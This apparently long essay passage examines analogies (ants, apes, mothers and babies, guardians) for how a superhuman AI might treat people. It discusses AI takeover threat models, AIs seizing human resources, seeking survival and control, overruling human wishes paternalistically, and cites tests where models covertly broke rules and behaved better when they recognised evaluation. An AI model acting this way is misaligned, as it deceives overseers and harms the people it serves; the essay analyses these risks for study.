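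Those who expect people and AI to trade can reply that no real market meets all of Ricardo's conditions, yet countries that are worse at making most things still find something to export. This is a good reason to expect people to keep some paid work alongside AI systems that cannot take anything by force, but a much weaker reason to expect it alongside an AI that could overpower everyone it traded with.

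### What could hold the stronger side to a bargain

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* uses an example to show why an AI might rob a person instead of trading with them. A person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person sells the AI a video for two hamburgers, each side uses half the energy it would have needed to make what it received. But the AI could have made 500 videos with the energy the person used for one. According to the essay, the AI would try to seize the energy of someone who makes a hundred videos a day even if its chance of success were only one in 50,000.

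Those odds assume that an attempt costs the AI nothing. If the attempt ended the trade, the AI would lose savings worth 50 videos a day, so it would need a better chance than one in a thousand. That is still a very low bar, but a penalty would raise it. In the example with A and B, let p be the probability that the AI succeeds in taking the person's resources, and let L be the penalty, measured in units of A, if it fails. Taking them is better for the AI than trading when

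3p − (1 − p)L > 0.5.

If the AI has a 50% chance of success, a penalty of 2 A is enough to make trading at least as good. At 90% the penalty has to be 22 A, and at 99%, 247 A. If success is certain, no penalty is large enough, because the AI will never incur it.

In *Of Justice*, part of his 1751 *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, the philosopher David Hume argues that justice exists only because it is useful. By justice he mainly means respect for property and promises. He imagines a species of rational creatures who live among people but are so weak in body and mind that they are "incapable of all resistance". He thinks people should treat such creatures gently, out of humanity, but justice would not restrain people, and the creatures would keep their possessions only as long as people let them.

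Since these creatures are rational, they could presumably talk, make offers and keep promises, and so meet the conditions for exchange that ants don't. But these abilities would not protect them. Grace explains why people don't buy the services they would like from ants, while Hume explains why a buyer that could simply take things would have no selfish reason to keep its word.

Hume thought that people plainly stand in this relation to animals. He added that Europeans, because of their superiority, had been tempted to imagine that they stood in the same relation to Native Americans, and had then abandoned justice and even humanity towards them. Native Americans in fact resisted for centuries, so a mistaken belief that the other side is helpless can be enough to make the stronger side stop treating it justly.

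Hume's view is hard to accept as an account of what people owe each other, because it seems to leave infants and severely disabled people without any claim to justice. A philosopher who bases rights on the capacity to suffer or to reason would say that Hume's creatures have rights whether or not they can fight back. But even if Hume is wrong about ethics, he could be right about how a purely self-interested power would behave.

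Law can protect a weak party because others will help enforce its rights. A shopkeeper can safely sell to a giant company because the company could be taken to court for simply taking the goods. In the example with A and B, an enforceable law against taking the person's resources would leave trade as the AI's best option. But the law would protect only what she already owned. Someone who owned nothing and earned only 1.5 A would have to rent the resources she lived on, competing with an AI willing to pay up to 3 A for them. She could starve without anyone breaking the law. People who owned land or shares in AI companies, or who had a legal right to an income, would be much safer.

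Someone would also have to enforce the law against the AI. People run the courts and armies today, but if AIs took over most of that work, people would depend on some AIs to restrain the others. AIs that owned property might want to keep laws against theft to protect themselves from each other, and robbing people might weaken those laws. However, legal systems have often protected property within one group while denying it to another. American slave owners, for example, could enforce contracts with each other in court, including contracts for the sale of people.

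Mutual dependence can protect the weaker side without a court, because the stronger side loses something if it destroys the weaker one. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives this as part of the reason powerful countries don't invade their trading partners. Much of a country's wealth is in its population and infrastructure, which an invader would damage and then have to rebuild. The same could hold for an AI that relied on people to run its power stations and make its chips. If losing the person in the example made the AI lose another 5 A, taking her resources would leave it 2 A worse off, so it would prefer to trade. AI depends on people in this way now, but the protection would disappear once machines could do the same work, and an AI that planned ahead would have a reason to build those machines.

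People don't always give good terms to a partner they depend on, either. The Hadza benefit greatly from honeyguides, yet they keep the birds hungry so that they continue guiding. In many parts of Africa, people and honeyguides no longer hunt for honey together. In some places, people partly blame beekeeping, which gives them honey without a guide, although damage to the bees' habitat seems to matter more. The birds can still find nests and call to people, but a beekeeper who leaves wax out for them does so because he likes having them around.

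## Shared goals: the anthill, the highway and moral regard

The beekeeper who leaves wax out for honeyguides cares about the birds a little and loses almost nothing by giving them the wax. In Hawking's analogy, nobody cares about the ants even that much. In Sutskever's, people love the animals in the path of the highway, but not enough to move the road. Both comparisons therefore depend on a claim about what the stronger side wants.

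### The indifference argument

According to Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, nearly all careful accounts of the danger from AI reject the film plot in which machines turn on people out of malice, and expect the harm to come from indifference. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out the reasoning in *But why would the AI kill us?* It needs four premises:

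1. The AI has goals that have nothing to do with people.
2. It could achieve those goals better with the land, energy and materials that people live on.
3. Leaving these resources to people would cost it something.
4. People could not stop it from taking them.

If all four are true, the AI takes the resources and people die, as the ants do. Soares answers the objection that space holds far more energy than Earth by saying that an indifferent AI has no reason to choose between them, because it can have both. It would use up Earth's plants and animals if they yielded more energy than it took to collect them. He adds a motive that has no counterpart in the anthill comparison. People who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might become a serious rival, so the AI would have a reason to get rid of them first.

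A wide gap in ability is not one of these premises. The fourth requires the AI to be strong enough to win, but a small advantage might be enough, and it might be in something other than intelligence. The owner of a factory that poisons a river need not be cleverer than the villagers who drink from it. A wide gap also does not cause harm by itself, as people's care for honeybees shows, so the claim that AI will be as far above us as we are above ants is not enough reason to expect it to harm us. Greater ability can still make the second premise more likely, because it creates new uses for things, as physicists did for uranium ore.

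A biologist who questioned Hawking on Reddit doubted the second premise. The biologist wrote that species compete for resources because billions of years of selection have favoured the ones that reproduced most, and that AI has no such history. In his reply, which Tegmark reprints, Hawking agreed that a designed AI could in principle have any goals, but relied on Omohundro's argument that resources help with almost any of them.

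The rest of the dispute is about the first and third premises. Let c be the share of all the resources an AI could ever use that it would lose by sparing people, and let v be the largest share it would give up for their sake. It spares them if

v > c.

A completely indifferent AI has a v of zero, so any c above zero is too much. If v is even slightly above zero, the outcome depends on how small c is.

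### Apes in the way of a dam

The Batang Toru forest in Sumatra provides a real counterpart to Hawking's dam, with apes in place of ants. All wild Tapanuli orangutans live there. These are the rarest great apes, and biologists recognised them as a separate species only in 2017. In November 2025 a cyclone caused floods and landslides that killed at least 1,200 people on the island. The disaster also killed at least 7% of the Tapanuli orangutans, as Teresia reports in *Deadly Sumatra floods wiped out at least 7% of rare orangutan population* (2026). Environmental groups blamed deforestation for the extent of the damage. Asia Daily's *Only an Estimated 658 Tapanuli Orangutans Remain* (2026) gives the latest estimate.

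The same disaster toppled five transmission towers and strained Sumatra's electricity supply. In response, the government is hurrying to open a 510-megawatt hydroelectric plant at Batang Toru, according to *Batang Toru hydropower plant fast-tracked to stabilize Sumatra’s fragile grid* (Karyza, 2026). The river runs through the orangutans' forest, but nobody needs to dislike orangutans to build there, because millions of people on the island want reliable electricity.

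Roads like the highway in Sutskever's example run through this forest too. Together with clearings, they have cut it into pieces, so apes that normally stay in the trees have to cross on the ground, where cars can hit them and hunters can shoot them. Mongabay's *Orangutan Tapanuli dan Jembatan Arboreal yang Menyatukan Kembali Hutannya di Batang Toru* (2026) reports that a foundation is already studying how it might build them a bridge through the canopy. Islamy and Ayuningtyas's *Pengayaan Vegetasi Jadi Prioritas untuk Sambungkan Habitat Orangutan Tapanuli* (2026) reports that others are planting trees and setting up corridors to reconnect the pieces. People do care about these apes and may build them a bridge over the road, but that concern did not keep the road out of the forest.

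Indonesian law forbids killing orangutans, and the ecologist Truly Santika and colleagues estimated in 2022 that governments, charities and companies had spent more than a billion dollars on protecting them between 2000 and 2019. Yet Borneo lost more than 100,000 orangutans between 1999 and 2015. In July 2026 Indonesia's deputy forestry minister blamed broken-up habitat and natural disasters for a fall of nearly 20% in the Sumatran and Tapanuli populations (Gunawan, 2026, *Sumatran, Tapanuli orangutan populations down nearly 20%, Forestry Ministry says*).

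Ants get almost no help from people and are doing well. Scientists estimated in 2022 that about 20 quadrillion of them are alive at any time, or some 2.5 million for each person. People readily poison them, but ants are small, breed quickly and can live in places that people don't need. An individual ape is safer from deliberate killing than an individual ant, but apes are in far more danger of extinction because, like people, they need a lot of land, and people want their forests for other things. Anyone who asks whether AI will treat people as ants or as apes may therefore be too quick to assume that it is better to be the ape.

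### What human concern follows

People may care about some animals more than others because those animals are more intelligent, are more closely related to us, have mental lives more like ours, or because caring about them requires us to give up little. Great apes rank high on the first three, so we have to look at other animals to find out which of those matters.

An animal's intelligence does not predict very well how people treat it. Pigs learn many tasks about as readily as dogs do, but people slaughter more than a billion pigs a year. Kinship with humans is an even worse predictor. Mice are more closely related to humans than dogs are, but people trap mice and take dogs to the vet.

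Likeness fits better, and some philosophers think moral regard should depend on it. In 1993 Cavalieri and Singer published a declaration in *The Great Ape Project* demanding rights to life, liberty and freedom from torture for all great apes. James Rachels, a contributor, argued that shared genes matter only because they give apes intelligence and emotional lives similar to ours. He relied on Aristotle's principle that like cases deserve like treatment unless there is a relevant difference. An ape's inability to read is a good reason not to offer it a university place, but not a reason to lock it up. But if people followed this principle consistently, they would treat pigs much better than they do.

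Many changes in how people treat animals happened because people had less to lose by treating them better. Whalers killed nearly three million whales in the twentieth century, and most countries then accepted a ban on commercial whaling that began in 1986. Whales were no more intelligent or closely related to people than before, but campaigners had changed many minds about them, which was easier because other oils had replaced whale oil. Similarly, the United States stopped funding invasive research on chimpanzees in 2015, after an expert panel had found most of it unnecessary.

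German law protects red wood ants, which eat forest pests, and when construction threatens a nest, volunteers may dig it up and move it. These ants are no more intelligent than the ones in Hawking's valley. People are most likely to spare animals when they like them or find them useful, and when doing so requires little sacrifice.

### Would AI see people as its chimpanzees?

The 2025 essay *Are We Their Chimps?*, by a writer who works on advanced AI, draws a hopeful conclusion from the comparison with chimpanzees. It argues that a capable enough AI that learned from a wide enough range of human knowledge would see that humans came before it and made it possible, much as people see their connection to chimpanzees. The AI would also share memories with people through millions of conversations. The essay concludes that the AI would identify with humanity and, because intelligent systems tend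 to preserve themselves, would preserve people as part of what it identified with. The essay lists eight conditions that developers would have to get right for this to happen.

The first commenter to object pointed out that chimpanzees don't have many rights. The essayist cited Jane Goodall in reply, who spent her life studying chimpanzees and campaigning for them. Another commenter replied that unusual intelligence wasn't what led Goodall to do this, and that top mathematicians don't regularly become conservationists. The essayist then argued that people neglect chimpanzees because human attention is limited, while a superintelligence could care about much more.

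Limited attention explains why most people rarely think about chimpanzees, but people who know exactly what a dam will do to a forest still build it because they want the electricity more. Knowing that people and apes are related has not been enough to protect apes either. Asa Gray, Darwin's leading American defender, told theologians at Yale in 1880 that people share a life with animals and must respect their rights, but people have done most of their clearing of ape habitat since then.

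The most careful commenter says that identifying with humanity is neither sufficient nor necessary for an AI to care about people. People identify with humanity and still kill each other, and an AI could value people while regarding them as entirely separate from itself, as the German volunteers value ants. If developers knew how to make an AI care about people, they could do it directly, without making it think of itself as part of humanity. This objection seems right, and it leaves the essay relying on a guess about what training will produce.

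Sutskever, whose highway comparison is the bleakest version, now hopes for something similar. In a 2025 interview that one of the commenters quotes, he proposed building AI that cares about all sentient life. He thinks this may be easier than making it care about humans alone, because a mind that models others with the same circuits it uses to model itself may come to feel for them. But humans are a tiny minority of the creatures that may be sentient, so an AI that gave every animal equal weight might reasonably decide that there are too many people.

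### How much would an AI have to care?

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI might spare people even if it cared about them very little. Commenting on Soares's post, he estimated that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources it could eventually have. Most of that gain would come from saving time, since keeping Earth habitable might slow the AI's expansion by about a month. The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated that the expansion of the universe puts about one five-billionth of the reachable galaxies out of range each year. At that rate, a month's delay would put about one 60-billionth of them out of range.

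A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. Christiano points out that people spend far more than that on protecting nature, and even on honouring gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He sees no reason to be confident that an AI would lack such preferences about the civilization that made it. People became kind to weaker creatures although evolution wasn't designed to make them kind, and developers at least try to make AI kind. They train it on the writing of people who are often kind, and reward it for being helpful.

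The record with orangutans supports part of this argument. People spent a billion dollars on them over twenty years, which is a little under a millionth of what the world produced in that time and hundreds of times the share that Christiano thinks an AI would need to spend on us. It wasn't enough, because people have only one planet and the orangutans' forest is a noticeable part of it. In the terms used above, v was fairly high, but c was higher. An AI with access to many galaxies would give up very little of its resources by sparing Earth, but one still confined to Earth would be in the position of the Indonesian government and would need to care much more about us to do so.

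Pausing would also be risky for an AI with rivals. If several were fighting each other or racing to expand, one that paused for a month might lose everything to one that did not. Christiano considers such competition the most likely reason for people to die after an AI takeover, and he put the chance that a takeover would kill billions at about 50%.

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website of their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that making an AI care a little is nearly as hard as making it care a lot, because it has to care in the right way. They accept for the sake of argument that an AI might devote a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want". Even then, it could grant every wish, including somebody's wish for the end of the world. It could hold people forever to the values of the 2020s, or alter them until they wanted things that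 it preferred. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might also want to change it, just as many conservationists, given the chance, would remove the mosquitoes that kill children and the parasites that eat their hosts alive.

Christiano answered a similar argument from Soares by saying that ordinary people stop and try something else when someone objects to their help. People can't ask orangutans what they think of a canopy bridge, but an AI could easily ask people whether they wanted to be edited. The list of disasters is therefore less convincing for an AI that cares what people answer. Being able to ask doesn't protect people if the AI cares about something that only resembles them. Soares told Christiano he thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans, and that he expected it to build an improved imitation and let the originals die.

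In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt tries to quantify the disagreement, assuming that AIs with the wrong goals have already taken over. He thinks it 85% likely that they would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they cared or because others would reward them for it. He gives a 20% chance that such a motive would not be enough, for example because the AIs were impatient or locked in a race. This makes it about 70% likely (0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68) that a small motive exists and is enough to keep industrial growth from killing everyone. After adding deaths from the takeover itself and other causes, he estimates a 25% chance of extinction and expects about half of all people to die.

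One reader accepted the structure of this estimate but could not put the chance of even slight care above 10 to 15%. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, objects instead that people would fight back, so he expects either fairly few deaths or no survivors, with little in between. All these numbers are guesses that nobody can check, but they do show that the disagreement is mostly about v, which the comparison with ants assumes is zero.

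Human survival would also be a low standard. Greenblatt notes that an AI with only a slight preference for keeping people alive might put them in a shelter and boil the oceans. A gorilla in a well-run zoo is alive because people care about gorillas, but it has no say in anything that matters to it.

### What tests can show about concern

The host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked Soares why people should not take hope from today's chatbots, which seem to be trying to help and mostly succeed. On their website, Yudkowsky and Soares warn against judging how much an AI cares by how often it behaves well. They argue that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% nice, because it could have many different reasons for acting that way.

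A commenter on the chimpanzee essay cites tests that illustrate the problem. In September 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research reported how often AI models secretly broke rules or withheld information in staged situations. After special training, the rate for OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. This shows that training can change how a model acts, but the models sometimes recognized that they were being tested, and they behaved better when they did.

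Tests like these measure honesty and obedience more than concern. To test for concern, researchers would have to give an AI a goal, put people in the way of it, and make sure the AI expected no punishment for harming them. They can do this on a small scale, and if an AI repeatedly gave up its goal to protect people, that would be real evidence that it cares. But researchers can't stage a situation in which the AI really has power over everyone.

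Whaling shows how much that can matter. Whalers already wanted whale oil in 1850, but they left blue whales alone because the animals were too fast for rowing boats and sank when they died. An observer might have concluded that people had no wish to hunt them. With steamships and explosive harpoons, whalers killed almost 30,000 blue whales in the 1930–31 season.

### Would a superior mind outrank us?

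What an AI would do to people is a separate question from what it would be entitled to do. Many people believe they may use animals for food or experiments because human minds are superior. If that is a good justification, it would apparently also allow a superhuman AI to treat people the same way.

The philosopher Colin McGinn uses this reversal in his essay for Cavalieri and Singer's book to argue that morality "should not be dictated by luck". He thinks that people treat their power over other species as part of the natural order, as a child from a comfortable family takes that comfort for granted, when it is really luck and another species could have become dominant. Films about aliens, vampires and murderous machines show that people half know this. Audiences side with the humans and don't think that being stronger puts the vampires in the right.

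McGinn ends with an idea for a film. A couple of million years from now, humans have grown sickly, while apes have become more intelligent and built a civilization. Some unscrupulous gorillas sell humans to laboratories and slaughterhouses, and bribe officials to legalize the trade. McGinn asks whether it would help the humans if they could say that their ancestors had stopped exploiting apes voluntarily, long before anyone could force them to. His apes are "a generally kind and decent species", so they might listen. A good precedent would not sway an indifferent AI, but it might influence one that had learned its morals from the human record.

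McGinn shows that weakness doesn't cancel a creature's moral claims, but not that every creature's claims are equal. Someone can agree that human superiority is a matter of luck and still think it matters. By the same reasoning, a superhuman AI's claims could outweigh people's. The philosopher Allen Buchanan offered a way to avoid that conclusion in a 2009 article on human enhancement. In his view, full moral status depends on crossing a threshold, roughly the ability to act on reasons and answer for what one does. Everyone who crosses it has the same status, even if some reason much better than others, just as a professor of politics gets no more votes than an eighteen-year-old. On this view a superhuman AI could have the same moral status as a person but not a higher one.

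Jeff McMahan, another philosopher, doubts that we can so easily stop at one threshold. If the mental differences between a chimpanzee and a person are large enough to raise the person's status, it is hard to rule out that equally large differences above the human level would do the same. It also looks suspiciously convenient that the only threshold lies just below most human beings. And that threshold excludes infants and some severely disabled people, whom few would want to treat the way we treat chimpanzees.

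Buchanan's defenders can fairly ask what a higher moral status would consist of. People already have rights against being sacrificed for the general good, and it is difficult to imagine a stronger protection. One possible answer is that it might be permissible to sacrifice a person to save several superior beings, but never the reverse. Many people already believe something like this about humans and animals, so the idea makes sense, even if it is unwelcome. McMahan's doubt therefore seems justified, though it gives no reason to think that a higher status exists.

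Even a mind that outranked people would not be morally free to ignore them. Most people think they outrank dogs, but they also think it is wrong to kill a dog to save a few minutes' driving. If Christiano is right that sparing humanity would take a billionth or less of an advanced AI's resources, the AI would need a very low opinion of human beings to justify killing them. The comparison with ants also assumes that low opinion.

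People can fear superhuman AI without believing that only humans matter. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares deny that they are siding with humans against machines. They think a rush to superintelligence would kill the people alive today and also ruin the hopes of those who look forward to new kinds of minds.

### Gentleness and the electric fence

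Carlsmith likes the second-species argument but regrets how much it leaves out, because it presents a new kind of mind only as a threat. In *Gentleness and the artificial Other* (2024), he contrasts two documentaries about people who approached animals in a different spirit. In one of them, *My Octopus Teacher*, the filmmaker Craig Foster dives every day in a South African kelp forest until a wild octopus reaches out and touches his hand. Carlsmith wishes people could approach AI with the same curiosity and respect, and he thinks some AIs may turn out to be fellow creatures whose interests count.

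The other film, *Grizzly Man*, is about Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers among bears in Alaska. He filmed them, sang to them and often declared his love for them. In 2003 a bear killed and ate him and his girlfriend. The director, Werner Herzog, looks at Treadwell's footage of the bears' faces and finds "no kinship, no understanding, no mercy".

Foster took little risk because he was the stronger party. People who meet a superhuman AI will be the weaker party, as Treadwell was, and Carlsmith thinks they will find it even harder than he did to judge what they are dealing with. A bear doesn't pretend to be a friend, but developers train AIs to seem human, and an AI may also have reasons to appear more attached to people than it is. Unlike the bears, it will understand people very well, perhaps better than they understand themselves. But understanding is only one of the three things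 Herzog looked for, and an AI could have it without the other two.

Carlsmith doesn't conclude that people should give up on gentleness. An enemy soldier has fears and a family, but people may still have to fight him. Treadwell was right that the bears were fellow creatures, but he mistakenly acted as though that made him safe. He refused to put an electric fence around his camp, although it would have done the bears no lasting harm.

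## Mothers and babies: when the stronger side cares for the weaker

Geoffrey Hinton doubts that people could build anything that would stop a superhuman AI the way an electric fence stops a bear. Like Hawking, he expects almost any intelligent AI to try to survive and gain control, so in August 2025 he proposed that developers give AI something like maternal instincts. Rogelberg quotes him as saying, "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me."

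### How the proposal developed

Hinton gave his example of a baby controlling its mother in 2023, two years before his proposal, in The Spectator's interview *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead*. He took little comfort from it. A mother can't stand her baby's crying and cares a great deal about its welfare, he said, and the two differ much less in intelligence than people and AI eventually will. He also used a baby to explain the danger. A baby in a high chair drops its spoon, and when its mother picks it up, the baby drops it again. Hinton thinks the baby is trying to get control of her, much as he expects AI to seek control of people.

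By late 2025 Hinton thought the example of mothers and babies showed a way to prevent an AI takeover, though he admitted in TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* that he had held this view for only a few months. He developed it in a lecture at Queen's University in Ontario, which Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026) summarises. He said technology executives were fantasising when they imagined a superintelligent assistant that takes their orders. He wanted AI to be deeply convinced that people matter more than it does. He thought some AIs would lack this conviction, and that the maternal AIs would have to restrain them because people could not. He also thought rival governments might share research on the problem, because none of them wants AI to take over. He called his own proposal "not very good".

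At a conference in New York in May 2026, Hinton spoke more broadly of making "beings that care about us" and complained that nobody was putting much effort into it (Lichtenberg 2026, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*). At a science festival in Tenerife in October, he again contrasted a mother with an obedient assistant (Magdaleno 2026, *KI als Mutter*). According to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026), he now asked whether a protective drive could last in a system able to rewrite its own code.

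His hope depends on four assumptions. The AI's attachment to people has to be stable, and the AI has to want to keep that attachment even when it could remove it. The AI has to recognize people's needs and wishes and be motivated to act on them. Developers also have to be able to create such an attachment, through training or some other means.

Even if all four are true, "control" overstates a baby's influence over its mother. A baby can get her out of bed at night, but it can't choose where the family lives or refuse a vaccination. If AI treated people this way, it would look after them and respond to their distress but make every important decision itself. Hinton's example gives much stronger support to the hope that people would survive than to the hope that they would stay in charge.

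### Why mammals care for their young

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton worked out when natural selection favours helping another animal at a cost to oneself. It does so when

rB > C,

where B is the benefit to the animal that gets help, C is the cost to the helper, both counted in offspring, and r is how closely the two are related. For a mother and her child, r is ½.

Robert Trivers showed ten years later that this also limits what a child can get. Caring for one child mainly reduces a mother's chance of raising others, and she is equally related to all of them. Selection therefore favours her continuing to care for it as long as ½B > ½C, or B > C. The child is related to itself by 1 but to a full sibling by only ½, so selection favours its demanding care as long as B > ½C. When B lies between ½C and C, the child wants more than its mother has evolved to give. The usual example is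 weaning, when the young animal keeps trying to suckle and the mother pushes it away. A giant panda that bears twins in the wild usually raises only one, even if the other cries loudly.

Hamilton's rule explains why care evolved, but a mother doesn't calculate relatedness. Hormones and brain circuits make her respond to her young. Female rats that have never given birth usually avoid pups. Around 1970 Joseph Terkel and Jay Rosenblatt gave virgin females blood from rats that had just given birth, and within a day they were behaving like mothers. But Rosenblatt had already found that hormones were not essential. When he kept virgin females with pups for about a week, they began carrying the pups to the nest and crouching over them, and males did the same. All these animals therefore have the circuit for care, which long exposure to pups can switch on, and the hormones of birth make care begin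 at once.

In 2014 Catherine Dulac's group at Harvard located part of this circuit in mice. Virgin males often attack pups, but when the researchers activated one small group of neurons, the males groomed the pups instead. Killing these neurons badly impaired parental care.

The circuit also depends on a signal from the young. A ewe learns her lamb's smell within hours of its birth and butts other lambs away. Shepherds have long used this to get a ewe to adopt an orphan, by dressing it in the skin of her own dead lamb. In people, the signals include crying and perhaps the large eyes and round face that the zoologist Konrad Lorenz described in 1943.

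Only part of this depends on kinship. *图灵奖和诺奖双料得主辛顿绝望改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal Sina (新浪网), argues that an AI shares no genes with people, so r is zero and rB can never exceed any cost. It concludes that nature rules out maternal love for another species. This confuses why care evolved with what an individual needs in order to care. Adoptive parents love children who are not related to them. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick until it is several times her own size, although the chick has thrown her eggs out of the nest. She responds to the chick's calls, which are so rapid that they sound like a whole brood.

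The argument from kinship is better at explaining why care lasts. Among mammals, mothers who cared too little left fewer descendants, so selection kept removing traits that weakened care. Hinton told The Spectator that AIs which made the most copies of themselves might displace the others, and that being nice to people would not obviously help them do it. In New York he said that competition between companies was already working like evolution and favoured the most capable AI. Customers could push the other way by choosing AI that treats them well, as breeders chose friendly dogs. But customers can choose only by what they see, and it is easier to see that an AI has a caring manner than to see whether it cares.

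### Can a machine care?

The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that human maternal instincts depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers don't have. In his view, a machine could at best simulate caring, and it might stop when the incentives changed (Boran, 2026, *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles*).

If Thagard means that only hormones can produce care, Rosenblatt's virgin rats are evidence against him, though they still had rat brains. Hinton also doesn't need an AI that feels what a mother feels, only one that reliably protects people. The point about incentives is harder to answer. A mother's body makes her distressed when her baby cries and relieved when it calms down, and she can't easily argue herself out of either feeling. Nobody knows whether training can attach an AI to people as firmly.

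Lichtenberg quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who went further in his reply to the New York talk. Marcus said researchers are creating "interactive fiction" that predicts what real beings would say, not beings themselves. If so, a chatbot's warm words are poor evidence of how it would act with power over people. But a program that feels nothing can still run a hospital or a weapon, so people would need it to act protectively even if Marcus is right.

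Other critics doubt that mothers have the instinct Hinton wants to copy. In Harrison Dupré's *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, the journalist Chelsea Conaboy argues that men constructed the idea of automatic maternal tenderness over decades and called it science. Many women don't feel close to their baby at first, and the bond often grows over time. Boran calls the metaphor sexist because it treats care as feminine and self-sacrifice as natural for women. She wants rules and accountability for the few companies that build AI, and she doesn't want a machine to be cast as a selfless caregiver.

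Hinton could answer most of this by saying "parent" instead of "mother". Israeli researchers reported in 2014 that in gay fathers raising a baby without a mother, a brain region involved in emotion and vigilance responded to the baby about as strongly as it did in mothers. The evidence that care is partly learned also weakens Thagard's objection. A computer would have little chance of bonding if that required the physiology of birth, but fathers and adoptive parents bond without giving birth, and if people can acquire the bond through experience, it is less absurd to hope that a machine could acquire something similar. However, a learned bond also varies more from one carer to the next, which is a problem for anyone who needs it never to fail.

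### Which part of a mother to copy

In Hinton's 2023 description, a mother can't stand her baby's crying and also cares about the baby's welfare. These two motives would have very different effects in an AI. The first can be satisfied by silencing the baby. In the nineteenth century, many British and American parents gave restless infants soothing syrups, and one of the best-selling, Mrs Winslow's, contained morphine. Most of these parents surely loved their children and didn't know the danger, but the syrup stopped the crying without removing its cause, and it killed some of the babies. An AI built only to find human distress unbearable might sedate people or stop listening to them.

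The same distinction determines whether an AI would keep its attachment. Suppose someone offers a mother a pill that would end her love for her child and let her sleep soundly every night. She judges the offer by what she cares about now, sees that the child would suffer, and refuses. Hinton relies on this reasoning when he says that most AI mothers would not want to lose the maternal instinct, since they would not want people to die. The argument works well for an AI that cares about welfare, but it fails for one that merely finds distress unpleasant, because that AI would have good reason to take the pill.

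The argument also leaves some risks open. An AI with several strong aims might weaken one to serve the others. An AI that designs its own successors would have to pass its care on without errors, a problem human mothers don't face because they don't design their daughters' brains. And by the same argument, if developers instilled a slightly wrong kind of care, the AI would refuse to give that up too.

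### Failure, smothering and growing up

Parents sometimes fail to care for their children. In 2023, American child-protection agencies confirmed about 546,000 victims of abuse or neglect and estimated that 2,000 children died from it. A parent was responsible in most cases. But the country has about 73 million children, so fewer than one in a hundred was a confirmed victim that year, and a defender of Hinton can argue that parental care is one of the most reliable motives we know.

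But children are spread among tens of millions of parents, who fail separately. If one AI looked after everyone, a single failure would affect everyone. Having many AIs would help only if they did not share the same fault. Parents also fail more often when care demands more of them. In the early nineteenth century, French parents left tens of thousands of babies a year at foundling homes, where a large share died. Most of these parents were poor or unmarried, and there is no reason to think they were born with weaker instincts than parents today. An AI would be much richer than they were, and looking after people might take only a tiny part of its resources.

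新浪网 repeats an objection from social media that an AI could care for people without obeying them. A mother who thinks motorcycles are dangerous may forbid her son to ride one, and an AI that thinks human bodies are fragile might keep everyone somewhere safe and make every decision for them. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, a friend of Hinton's, rejects his framing for a similar reason and calls for AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

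This problem remains even if the weaker side can signal its wishes, as a baby does. People can tell an AI far more than a baby can tell its mother, so the AI would certainly know what they want. But the parent of a three-year-old also knows that the child doesn't want to wear a seat belt, and fastens it anyway. Whether a carer acts on a wish depends on what the carer thinks of the judgement behind it. In Tenerife, Hinton said that machines might understand things that the human brain can't, just as rats will never understand prime numbers. An AI that saw people this way could love them and still overrule them about almost everything.

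Parents overrule small children partly because the arrangement is temporary. Good parents want their children to become able to manage without them, and give up control as that happens. People would not grow up to match a superhuman AI, so the point at which parents normally give up control might never come. Some parents care for a severely disabled child all their lives, so parents can be devoted to a child who will never become independent. The better parents also let such children make whatever decisions they can. But a healthy adult has plans, friendships and opinions that no baby has, and would lose far more under such care.

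Boran quotes Hinton as saying that people need AI mothers instead of AI assistants, because you can fire an assistant but "you can't fire your mother". Hinton meant that people won't be in charge anyway. His critics consider the proposal dangerous because nobody could dismiss a carer that turned out to be cruel, or kind in the wrong way.

### Cats, dogs and legal guardians

Hinton says that a mother and her baby are the only example of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one, but cat owners and their cats are arguably another. In 2009, Karen McComb and colleagues at the University of Sussex recorded the purrs of cats that wanted food. These purrs contained a high component similar in pitch to a baby's cry, and people found them more urgent and less pleasant than ordinary purrs, even if they had never owned a cat. When the researchers removed the high component, the purrs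 sounded less urgent.

The cat is probably not an independent example, since it seems to exploit the response that people evolved for babies. But it does show that this response can extend to another species, even a much less intelligent one. It also shows how limited such influence may be. A cat decides when its owner wakes up, but the owner decides whether the cat goes outside, has kittens or lives. Animal shelters in the United States put down roughly 600,000 cats and dogs in 2024.

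Dog breeding shows another danger of care that responds to cues. Many people find flat faces and large eyes appealing, so breeders have exaggerated them in pugs and French bulldogs. Many of these dogs have trouble breathing, even though their owners are often devoted to them. An AI whose affection depended on particular human features might likewise alter people to exaggerate those features, and regard the result as an improvement.

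Unlike a mother's care, legal guardianship doesn't depend on love. When an adult can't manage their own affairs, a court can appoint a guardian, who must act in the interests of that person, called the ward. The protection comes from the court, which can demand accounts and replace a guardian who cheats. It doesn't always work. In Nevada, April Parks made a business of becoming guardian to elderly people and took their money until the state prosecuted her. In 2019 a judge sentenced her to at least 16 years in prison. The singer Britney Spears spent thirteen years under a similar arrangement, mostly controlled by her father, while she recorded albums and performed in Las Vegas. She could say clearly what she wanted, but she still needed a judge's agreement to be freed.

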